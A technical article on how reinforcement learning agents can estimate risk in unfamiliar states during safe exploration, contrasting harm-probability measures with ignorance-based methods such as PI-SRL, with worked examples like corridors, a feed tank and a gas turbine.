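# Risk measures for unknown states in safe exploration of reinforcement learning

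## Learning by trial where a mistake can do damage

Safe exploration in reinforcement learning deals with harm a system causes while it is still learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising such harm, and undesirable behaviour generally. A reinforcement learning system improves by trying things out, and some of its actions will lead to situations it has never met. A risk measure assigns each situation a number, which the system uses to decide how cautious to be. Past experience can supply this number for familiar situations but not for unfamiliar ones, where researchers have disagreed about whether it should express the probability of harm or the extent of the system's ignorance.

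### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by acting in an environment. This is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number that scores the step. In one common test problem in this field, a model helicopter has to hover on the spot. The state lists the helicopter's position, velocities, rates of rotation and orientation, and an action is a setting of the controls. The reward is higher the closer the helicopter stays to its target.

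The next state can depend partly on chance, since a gust of wind can carry the helicopter somewhere the controls alone would not. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An agent usually starts without knowing them and has to find out by acting.

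A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Many tasks run in episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and a new one begins from a fresh starting state. A crash ends an episode, and so does a normal finish; terminal states that involve damage go by the name of error states. The return adds up the rewards from time t onwards, with later ones discounted:

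G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The value function V_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Q_π(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Since an expectation is an average, a policy that usually does very well but occasionally ends in disaster can still rank highest.

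An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never discover that it had underrated the others, so it has to explore. The simplest way is to act at random now and then. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a randomly chosen one with probability ε. In a comparison that Murphy reproduces, with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time, whether the two estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration weights each action by the exponential of its estimated reward, which raises the figure to 45% in the first case and cuts it to almost zero in the second. This is an improvement only if the estimates are informative, and they may not be for actions the agent has never tried. An exploration bonus adds reward for actions the agent has seldom taken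 in a given state, which makes it more likely to try them.

### Why safe exploration is a separate problem

Exploratory mistakes matter little in a video game, where an agent can die millions of times while learning to play. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that outside games, a badly chosen exploratory action may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot get out of. The ε-greedy rule picks exploratory actions at random, and R-max, another standard method, is optimistic about every action the agent has not yet tried. Neither method does anything to avoid danger. Amodei and colleagues thought more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan over many steps can do more harm than one that makes isolated random moves. They also thought a little prior knowledge should help a lot. For example, a person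 who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

A penalty for crashing, the obvious remedy, has no effect on the helicopter's behaviour until the first crash, however large the penalty in the reward function. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) points out that an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

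Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how well penalties prevent catastrophic actions. They used model-free agents, which learn values or policies directly from experience without building a model of the environment. They argue that, without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They chose three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic. In Pong, a catastrophe occurred when the paddle came near the bottom of the screen, and in Road Runner, when the player lost a life on the first level. In these two games, they set the penalty well above the most reward an agent could earn in a whole episode, so that an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Penalised agents caused far fewer,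 but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling towards zero.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions mainly because it forgot the danger as training continued. The researchers blocked these actions and counted how often the agent still attempted them. While it was still learning, the agent made 0.012 attempts per episode when it sampled actions from its policy's probabilities, and 0.079 when it always took the most likely action. With learning switched off, the figures fell to 0.003 and 0, so randomness in the choice of action was not the main cause. An unblocked agent that forgot the danger had to cause the catastrophe again to relearn it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3.

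These experiments used toy catastrophes and deep-learning agents from 2017, and better training might well cure the forgetting. It would not prevent the first catastrophe, because the agent learns about harm only by suffering it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent might perhaps avoid even the first one if it built a good model of the world while exploring safe regions, then used that model to work out which actions are catastrophic elsewhere. Chemists similarly know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

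Designers can also give an agent knowledge before it makes a damaging mistake, but each method has limits. They can program the avoidance by hand, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. According to Amodei and colleagues, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Training in a simulator keeps the crashes out of the real world, but Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many of the tasks where safety matters most. An expert can also demonstrate the task, but an agent that only copies the expert cannot outperform the expert, and an agent that tries to do better will eventually reach a state that no demonstration covers. What it should do there depends partly on the kind of uncertainty it faces.

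### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment that remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more experience would reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and an observer tries to estimate that figure. The estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points after 10 flips and about 1.5 after 1,000. This uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic. The next flip is still as unpredictable as the first, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives a similar example with an agent that plays arcade games. Before play starts, the designer has epistemic uncertainty about which game the agent will face and how it works. If the game is Tetris,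 the shape of each new piece is aleatoric, because it is random and practice won't help the agent predict it.

The line between uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from incomplete knowledge depends partly on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. A helicopter without a wind sensor has to treat gusts as chance, but with one it can learn how to respond to some of them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports a more general doubt in recent research about whether the two kinds separate cleanly in large models, where they often interact. Safe exploration still needs the distinction, because experience reduces only the uncertainty that comes from incomplete knowledge. Repeated visits to an unfamiliar state lower the uncertainty about it, although the first visit may do damage. Once the chance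 of a crash in a state is known, further visits confirm the danger without lowering it.

### Four things an agent may not know about a state

"Unknown" is an ambiguous word for a state, because an agent can lack at least four separate pieces of knowledge about it:

- whether it has been in this state, or in one much like it, before
- which action is a good one to take there
- what the available actions lead to
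- whether the outcome is harmful

A state can be unknown to an agent in several ways, which often occur together but need not. A helicopter agent may have entered the same spin fifty times and crashed every time, so that it can predict the crash but still has no good action for that state. An agent that copies a teacher has an action that works but can't predict what any other action would do. An agent may also be able to predict consequences without recognizing which ones are harmful. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot, trained elsewhere, that meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. The robot might predict perfectly well where the soap will go without having learned that this result is bad. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction, tracing disasters to ignorance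 of either the environment's dynamics or the reward function. A better model of the dynamics would help only with the first kind of ignorance.

In the literature, an unknown state is mainly one for which the agent lacks a good action. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state unknown when the agent has no stored action that applies to it. The agent detects this by familiarity, measured as the state's distance from those in its memory. Distance matches the definition only if nearby states require similar actions, an assumption the method depends on. The definition does not depend on harm, so an unknown state may be deadly or perfectly safe.

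### Two families of methods

The survey by García and Fernández covers methods for learning a policy with a high return when safety matters during learning, during later use, or both. It sorts them into two families. Methods in the first replace expected return as the objective with a criterion that accounts for risk, for instance by maximising the worst-case return, subtracting a measure of risk from the expected return, or ruling out policies that break a constraint. Methods in the second keep the objective and change how the agent explores. Some use outside knowledge, such as initial information about the task, demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during learning. Others use a risk measure to make some exploratory actions more likely than others. The survey acknowledges that the families overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. The division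 still distinguishes using a risk measure to change the agent's objective from using one to guide which actions it tries while learning.

### Three corridors

A robot stands where three corridors begin. It has crossed corridor A 100 times and fallen on 30 of those crossings. It has never entered corridor B, which is harmless, or corridor C, which ends in a drop, so it has no data on either. How risky should the robot rate each corridor?

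## Risk as the probability of harm

The robot fell on 30 of its 100 crossings of corridor A, so the best estimate of its chance of falling next time is 0.3. Researchers who measure risk by harm want a number like this for every state. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined the risk of a policy as the probability that it takes the agent into a fatal state. Most work at the time used "risk" to mean the variance of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the definition further and tried it on an industrial control problem. This definition gives the risk of all three corridors a clear meaning, but the robot may not be able to find the value for B and C without entering them.

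### Harm as a second reward signal

Let Φ be the set of error states. The harm-based risk of a state s under a policy π is the probability that an agent starting in s and following π ever enters Φ:

ρ_π(s) = P(s_t ∈ Φ for some t | s_0 = s)

An error state has a risk of 1, and a harmless terminal state, such as a normal landing, has a risk of 0. In any other state, the risk depends on the policy. The same hover in the same wind might have a risk of 0.01 under a skilled pilot's policy and 0.9 under a random one.

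Geibel and Wysotzki showed that the ordinary machinery of reinforcement learning can compute this probability. Alongside the reward, the agent receives a second signal c, which is 1 on the step that enters an error state and 0 on every other step. Since an error state ends the episode, the signal can add up to only 0 or 1 over a whole episode. The expected value of such a sum is the probability that it equals 1. For any state outside Φ, therefore,

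ρ_π(s) = E[c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + … | s_0 = s]

Risk is a value function for the signal c with a discount factor of 1, and it obeys the same kind of recursive equation as any other value function. For a state s that is not terminal,

ρ_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) ρ_π(s′)

The risk of a state is the average risk of the states that may follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the next step leads to an error state, which has a risk of 1, with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state with a risk of 0.05. The current state's risk is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

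An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate the risk from experience. It keeps an estimate ρ̂(s, a) for each action in each state, and after each step it moves this estimate towards what has just happened:

ρ̂(s, a) ← (1 − α) ρ̂(s, a) + α [c + ρ̂(s′, a′)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and a′ is the action the agent would choose in the new state s′. If s′ is terminal, the last term drops out.

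The discount factor of 1 matters because with a factor of 0.9, a certain crash ten steps further off would count as only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Geibel and Wysotzki sometimes use a discounted risk anyway because convergence is then easier to guarantee, but they acknowledge that it understates the actual risk.

### Setting a limit on risk

A helicopter that only minimised ρ might never take off. Geibel and Wysotzki let the user choose a threshold ω, the highest probability of harm the user will accept. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk is at most ω in every starting state of interest. To find one, it combines the two value functions:

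V_ξ(s) = ξ V_π(s) − ρ_π(s)

The weight ξ starts at 0, where the agent ignores reward and learns the policy with the lowest risk. If the risk of even this policy exceeds ω, no policy meets the limit. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, relearning the policy each time, until the risk in some state of interest exceeds ω. It keeps the last policy that stayed within the limit. This search is a heuristic that considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and it can miss the best policy.

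A large negative reward for error states would also make an agent avoid them. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the user would not know how much risk remains. In a chemical plant, where the return stands for the yield, a penalty would also mean weighing an explosion that might kill people against yield. The two approaches are mathematically close. When the risk has the same discount factor as the reward, maximising ξV − ρ gives the same optimal policies as subtracting 1/ξ from the reward on entering an error state. But with a penalty the user has to guess its size, whereas with a threshold the user chooses a tolerable probability and the algorithm finds the weight ξ.

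A small grid world illustrates this exchange. Of its 36 squares, 11 are error states, which lie along two edges. One goal lies next to them and another in the far corner. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21, and reaching a goal earns a reward of 1. Geibel and Wysotzki set ω at 0.13. The policy with the highest value averaged 0.46 but broke the limit in two squares. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit in all 25 harmless squares and averaged 0.442, only slightly less. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that also kept to the limit in all 25. In the discounted version, which produced the same policy, this weight corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56, which would be hard to guess from a tolerance of 13%.

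### The feed tank

In the industrial problem, a tank feeds a distillation column. Liquid flows in at a rate that varies randomly around a known schedule, and a controller chooses the outflow over 16 time steps. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, and the reward is minus the squared deviation from that value. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75, and any level outside this range is an error state.

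A constant outflow of 0.8 would earn the maximum reward. But the average inflow in the first four steps is 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5, and each unit of inflow above the outflow raises the level by 0.1. On an average day the level would climb to 0.74, just below the limit, and on a slightly wetter day it would exceed the limit. To reduce the risk, a controller has to release more than 0.8 early on and lose some reward.

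Li, Wendt and colleagues solved this problem analytically in 2002, assuming normally distributed inflows and linear dynamics. With a permitted violation probability of 20%, their solution had a total squared deviation of 0.0123, against 0.00758 for the learned controller. At 10%, the figures were 0.0484 and 0.02. The comparison favors the learned controller, because it could use the tank level at each step, while the analytical solution was a schedule fixed in advance. When Geibel and Wysotzki trained a fixed schedule too, it did better than the analytical one at 20% (0.0104) and worse at 10% (0.0622). Much of the advantage therefore came from feedback. The learning method does apply more widely, and it also handled a version with limits on the concentrations of two substances, nonlinear dynamics and inflows that were not normally distributed. The lowest risk it could reach in that version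 was 0.062, so it could not provide a policy that met a 5% limit.

The tank also shows why harm and variability need separate measures. Geibel and Wysotzki ran an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that treats risk as variability in the return, and changing its risk setting made no difference. Holding the outflow at 0.8 gives a deviation of zero in every episode, including those in which the tank overflows, so the return does not vary.

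The controller learned entirely in simulation, where it could overflow the tank any number of times. The threshold ω limits the risk of the final policy but not the number of accidents during learning. García and Fernández later compared the algorithm with their own ignorance-based method, which they designed for settings where accidents during learning matter.

### States that are lost before anything goes wrong

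Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explore a real industrial plant without a single accident. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ, and they grade states by what the agent can still do about fatal transitions:

- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
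- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither.

These grades depend on whether the agent can rule out harm, not on how likely the harm is. A state is supercritical whether the best policy crashes from it once in a million attempts or every time. If the minimum risk in the full feed-tank problem really is 6.2%, the problem would start in a supercritical state, but Hans and colleagues require exploration to start in a safe one.

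Their test problem is a simplified gas turbine with two state variables, fuel f and humming h. Humming is a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. With f′ for the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

h′ = max(2 f′ h, f′/5)

r = 4 f′² − ((h′ − f′/5) / 5)²

More fuel increases power and raises the reward until the humming term outweighs the gain in power. The threshold τ is −1. The simulation is deterministic, so under any given policy the risk of a state is either 0 or 1.

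Two turbines both have a humming of 3, but their fuel levels are 0.9 and 0.6. The operator cuts the fuel at every step in both. The first row gives the reward for arriving in the starting state.

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 | 0.55 | 3.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 0.59 |
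| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 | 0.45 | 2.97 | 0.48 |

The turbine at 0.9 crosses the fatal threshold on the third step, and no other policy could have prevented this. Cutting at every step keeps the humming as low as possible, so the humming reaches at least 12.24 by then under any policy. That much humming lowers the reward by at least 5.8, and the fuel term can add at most 4. The turbine's initial state was therefore supercritical, although its reward was more than twice that of the other turbine.

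The difference comes from the factor 2f′, which makes the humming grow while the fuel is above 0.5 and shrink when it is below. The operator faces only one step of growth when starting from 0.6, but seven when starting from 0.9, which together would multiply the humming almost tenfold.

The state with fuel 0.6 and humming 3 is safe under the definitions because the turbine can still recover after any single action, but two careless actions in a row can make a fatal transition unavoidable. Raising the fuel once gives fuel 0.65 and humming 3.9, a critical state from which the operator can still recover by steadily cutting the fuel. Raising it again gives fuel 0.7 and humming 5.46. The reward there is fairly high, at 0.83, but a fatal transition follows within two steps whatever the operator does.

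An agent that judges states by their current reward will therefore notice the danger too late. Hans and colleagues give it a backup policy, which is a controller trusted to act safely, and a safety function. For each action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took that action and followed the backup policy from then on. The agent tries an action only if this minimum stays above −1. It learns the function from exploration data by fitting a quadratic in fuel and humming to nearby samples, and it relies on extrapolation for actions it has not tried. The agent explores outwards from the starting state in levels, trying all the acceptable actions on one level before moving to the next.

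They tested this with two backup policies. One was a hand-written rule that raises the fuel when it is at or below 0.4 and cuts it otherwise. The agent learned the other from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. Neither exploration caused a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space. Policies computed from the resulting data earned average rewards between 1.132 and the optimum of 1.166. The agent explored a smaller area with the learned backup policy. That policy was less safe than it could have been, so the estimated minimum rewards were lower and the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily.

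The result depends on favourable conditions, namely two smooth variables, no randomness and a safe start. When the dynamics are uncertain, whether a state is recoverable also becomes a matter of probability. Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate the safety function's error. Although their method defines safety by harm, it does not rely on the safety function alone in unknown states. Reaching such a state triggers the backup policy, which leads the agent back to familiar states.

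### The estimate for a state nobody has visited

Corridors B and C have true risks of 0 and 1, but the robot has only its estimates ρ̂, and the update rule changes an estimate only after the robot has tried the corresponding action. A corridor the robot has never entered therefore keeps the ρ̂ that the programmer set before training. Zero is a natural choice for this initial value, but it makes the robot treat both corridors as safe.

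The robot's ratings are then 0.3 for A and 0 for B and C. A rule that picks the lowest risk sends the robot into B or C, with no basis in the data for choosing between them. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm would do the same in its opening phase, when ξ is 0 and the agent minimises only risk. In a simulator this is harmless and even helps, because it works like an exploration bonus and gets the agent to try everything. On a real robot, however, the phase meant to find the safest policy would favour the corridors on which the robot has the least data.

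One fall may not be enough to correct the mistake. If corridor B is closed and the learning rate is 0.1, the first fall in C raises its estimate from 0 to 0.1, which is still below the 0.3 for A. The next two falls raise it to 0.19 and 0.27. The robot goes back to A only after the fourth fall, which raises the estimate for C to 0.34. With a learning rate of 1, a single fall would be enough, but the estimate for A would be reset to either 0 or 1 after every crossing.

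The default value of zero also affects the estimates for states that lead to unvisited ones, because the update for each state uses the estimate for the next. A room whose only exit is corridor C could therefore look perfectly safe until the robot has fallen.

Starting from 1 causes the opposite error. The robot treats B and C as certain to cause harm, so it stays in corridor A, where it falls 30% of the time, and never learns that B is harmless. A default of 0.5 leads to the same behaviour, since it is also above 0.3. No single default can be right for both B and C, because their risks differ and the robot has no data to tell them apart. Whoever picks the default is deciding how the robot should treat corridors it hasn't tried, but the number is stored in the table as if it were a measured probability of harm.

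Most current systems replace the table with a neural network, which gives an estimate for every input. For an unfamiliar state, it extrapolates from the states in its training data. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, explain why this extrapolation can underestimate the risk. They train a safety policy in simulation, along with critics, which are networks that estimate how many steps the policy needs to bring the system back to a safe region. For a state that is already lost, the true number of steps is infinite. Because a network is a continuous function, it cannot jump from a small number to infinity at the boundary, so it rates some unsafe states as safe. They counter this by adding an estimate of how close the system will come to a terminal state.

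This helped but did not remove the problem. An agent learning to move a cart with a pole balanced on it made between 0 and 27 mistakes per training run, depending largely on which pretrained safety policy it used. All the mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means the switch came too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly just beforehand, a sign that they had seen little data from that part of the state space.

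*SEVI* (2026) measured such errors in experiments with robots outside their training conditions. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe runs and the accuracy on unsafe runs, for which guessing scores 0.5. A critic that gives a single risk estimate scored 0.66 on one task and 0.58, little better than guessing, on another. A critic that also estimated its own epistemic uncertainty scored 0.80 and 0.74.

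Extrapolation can also work well. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure would be far too restrictive for a general-purpose robot. It trained a small network to detect failures from the internal features of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On average over the simulated benchmarks, the detector ranked a failed run above a successful one 81% of the time for tasks in the training set and 78% of the time for tasks it had never seen. Failures on different tasks apparently produce similar internal features in these models. An estimate of harm can therefore carry over to new states if harm there resembles harm in the training data. Corridor C allows this only if the robot's sensors pick up something that drops have in common.

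Some methods raise the estimated probability of harm where data are missing. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) takes this approach but reports that failures still occur when the permitted risk is set to zero, mainly because the critic is inaccurate early in training.

### Why rare damage is hard to learn

The estimated risk can also be wrong for a state the robot has visited. If the robot had crossed a corridor 100 times without falling, the corridor's estimated risk would be 0, yet with a true risk of 3% per crossing, the robot would still avoid falling in all 100 crossings about one time in twenty. Rarer damage takes more visits to observe.

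Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. Their failure predictor is the same quantity as ρ, the undiscounted value of a reward of 1 for failing. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a tester would need more episodes than training had taken, and one fall is far too little data to train a predictor. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Of these, 36 never fell in random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

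They solved this by learning from weaker agents. Earlier versions of the humanoid fell much more often, and a predictor trained on those falls could identify starting positions that were likely to make the final version fall too. Testing with this predictor found a failure in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways, so it would miss a type of failure that occurs only in situations weak agents never reach.

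An agent that keeps learning has the further problem that it fails less often as it improves, which leaves it less data about failure. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a simulated four-legged robot together with a critic that predicts whether the robot will soon fall. As falls become rare in the training data, the critic gets worse at recognizing a coming fall, much as the Pong agents of Saunders and colleagues forgot which actions were catastrophic. Ju and colleagues therefore store falls in a separate memory and draw 80% of each training batch from it. A critic trained on that mix will tend to overestimate how often the robot falls, which is less dangerous than underestimating it.

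On flat ground with random shoves, their critic gave warning about 30 steps before a fall, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an earlier predictor. Its accuracy in the last few steps was only about 0.62, no better than SafeFall's, and on uneven ground it was 0.58. The early warning is useful, but with accuracy this low, the critic's output is far from a reliable probability of harm.

### A failure predictor on a real robot arm

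Estimating the probability of harm requires examples of harm, and a designer who does not want the agent to produce them must get them elsewhere. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide freely with a moving obstacle in a practice grid, then trained a classifier to recognise states in which a collision might be two steps away. The classifier was right 92% of the time, and the agent used it in larger, unfamiliar grids. However, the new grids had the same kind of obstacle, and the classifier's only inputs were the obstacle's distance and direction and the agent's direction.

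Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, apply the same principle to robot arms. They start with a policy that has already learned a task from demonstrations and will be improved through further practice. They want to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as a ball rolling out of reach or a fragile object hitting a wall. Before practice begins, they also train a recovery policy and a world model. The recovery policy learns from demonstrations how to get out of situations close to failure. The world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, learns from both successful and failed runs, and one of its outputs estimates whether a given step counts as a failure.

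During practice, the world model simulates the next few steps from the current state and the task policy's proposed action. It adds up the predicted failures, discounting later ones, to give a short-range version of ρ. If the total is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy keeps learning while the world model and recovery policy stay fixed, so the predictor retains what it learned about old failures but cannot learn about new ones.

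In four simulated tasks, this cut episodes with failures by an average of 43.6% over a million training steps, compared with the same learning method without protection. On a real Franka arm, with 50 training episodes on each of three tasks, failures fell by 73.1% and average performance improved. Failures still occurred in many simulated episodes, from 879 in a soccer task to 3,393 in a task where the arm had to push a fragile object around a wall.

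Li and colleagues also replaced the world model with a simpler critic that learns a discounted ρ through a recursive update similar to Geibel and Wysotzki's. Failures rose in all four tasks, with the smallest increase at 14%, and rose by 92% in the soccer task (from 879 to 1,687). Simulating the next few steps evidently estimates harm better than a single learned number does, at least where a rolling ball makes the outcome hard to judge from the current state.

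The protection depends on earlier failures. For the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues collected between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions from failing runs by adding noise to the pretrained policy, so that the failures would match those likely to occur in practice. A person steered the real arm by remote control into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet. Collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task, which is little effort when a failure only drops a ball on the floor. They leave unfamiliar kinds of failure to future work, and suggest training much larger models on failures from many tasks and robots. To warn the robot about corridor C, someone would first have to send a robot over the drop, or already know about the drop and build a simulator that includes it.

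## Risk as not knowing what to do: known and unknown states

The robot cannot work out how dangerous corridor C is, but it can tell that it has never been there. Some researchers therefore measure a state's risk by its distance from the states the agent knows. García and Fernández used this idea in an algorithm called Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). The agent stores states in memory, each with an action, and explores by varying those actions slightly. When the agent reaches a state too far from all those in memory, a backup policy takes control.

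### The case base and the threshold

The memory, or case base, is a set of cases. Each case c_i = (s_i, a_i, V(s_i)) holds a state, an action for that state and an estimate of the return that follows. The agent compares a new state s with the stored states by Euclidean distance, which combines the differences in all the state variables:

d(s, s_i) = √( Σ_j (s_j − s_{i,j})² )

Here j runs over the state variables. A state is known if the nearest stored state lies within a threshold θ, and unknown if it does not. The ignorance-based risk is a step function of that distance:

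u(s) = 0 if min_i d(s, s_i) < θ, and 1 otherwise

The known region Ω is the union of the balls of radius θ centred on the stored states. Inside Ω, the agent uses the action of the nearest case, but it has no action to use elsewhere. The agent needs no record of accidents to compute u for a state it has just entered.

The safety claim assumes that the known region contains no error states (Ω ∩ Φ = ∅) and that an agent that starts inside it and follows the stored actions never leaves it. Together, these assumptions imply that the harm-based risk ρ is zero throughout the known region. The first assumption would not be enough alone. The gas turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3 had not yet crossed the fatal threshold but could no longer avoid crossing it, so a known region without error states could still include that state. Both assumptions also cover the whole ball around each stored state,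 most of which the agent has never visited.

If the robot stored its crossings of corridor A, A would have a risk of 0, while B and C would have a risk of 1. The 0 would be badly wrong, because the robot falls on 30% of its crossings of A. PI-SRL excludes such a memory by assuming that the first cases come from a backup policy that already performs the task safely. The risk of 1 for B and C means that the backup policy takes over if the robot enters either corridor, whereas a high estimate of ρ would keep the robot out.

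### Copying the backup policy

In the first stage of PI-SRL, the agent learns to imitate the backup policy. The memory starts empty, so at first every state is unknown and the backup policy makes every decision. Whenever the backup policy acts in an unknown state, the agent stores the state and the action as a new case. In known states, the agent copies the action from the nearest case. In the car-parking task, the agent hardly needed the backup policy after 40 to 50 trials.

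Simply recording everything the backup policy does can work much worse. In the helicopter task, an agent that stored 600,000 cases from 100 episodes still crashed continuously. García and Fernández attribute the crashes to small copying errors, which add up until the helicopter is far from every stored case and the action from the nearest one no longer suits the situation. In PI-SRL, the agent flies part of the time while it builds its memory, so its own errors take it to such states while the backup policy can still supply the right action.

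The threshold θ needs a value before any of this starts. If it is too large, the agent treats unknown states as known and may do damage. García and Fernández run the backup policy once and take the mean distance between successive states:

θ = [d(s_1, s_2) + d(s_2, s_3) + … + d(s_{n−1}, s_n)] / (n − 1)

The known region therefore extends about one time step's movement beyond each stored state. The rule is convenient and requires no accidents, but it measures how far the backup policy moves in one time step, not how far from a stored state the stored action remains safe. It works only where these two distances agree.

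The table lists the thresholds for the four simulated tasks, the maximum number of cases, and the average reward per episode, which for the business simulator is profit in millions of euros.

| Task | θ | Maximum cases | Backup policy | PI-SRL copy | Copy that stores everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 0.01 | 207 | 4.75 | About the same | About the same |
| Pole balancing | 0.02 | 12,572 | 9,292 | 9,230 | 8,055 |
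| Helicopter | 0.3 | 49,735 | −78,036 | −85,130 | Far lower, with constant crashes |
| Business | 100 | 513 | 5.24 | 4.02 | 3.98 |

The copies performed somewhat worse than the original in the helicopter and business tasks, but they were safe in all four tasks. García and Fernández therefore describe PI-SRL as completely safe if it stops after this stage, though the agent would then be no better than the controller it copied.

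### Exploring around known actions

In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the copied policy. It first runs the policy for some episodes and averages the returns to estimate V(s_i) for each case. Then it starts to explore:

- In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
- In an unknown state, the backup policy acts, and it stays in control until the agent is back in a known state.

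García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter because more noise takes the agent further beyond the border of the known region. The noise also breaks the assumption that the agent never leaves that region, since a single noisy action can carry it across the border. Handing over to the backup policy then works only if the agent has not landed in an error state and the policy can still bring it back.

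After each episode, the agent decides what to keep. It discards the whole episode unless the total reward is within 5% of the best so far. For each noisy action in an episode it keeps, it computes

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. In that case, the noisy action replaces the stored one. The agent also adds the unknown states it passed through, with the backup policy's actions, so that they become known. When the memory is full, it deletes the cases it has used least.

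These rules protect the memory from bad episodes, but the agent usually learns nothing from a crash. The episode earns too little reward to change the memory, so the agent may try the same noisy action again. A poor action can also pass the test δ > 0 because of a lucky gust. García and Fernández acknowledge that this way of updating can be understood as risk-seeking.

They recommend starting with a σ of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is high. A user who follows this advice may have to cause some accidents to find out how much noise is too much.

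### What happened in the four tasks

In the parking task, a car has to drive around an obstacle into a garage without hitting anything. The agent controls only the steering, and the simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action. At σ = 0.0009, the agent had no collisions but performed little better than the backup policy. At σ = 0.09, it earned the most reward, about 6.1 per trial compared with the backup policy's 4.75, but collided in an average of 78.8 of the 500 trials. At σ = 0.9, it collided even more often and earned less.

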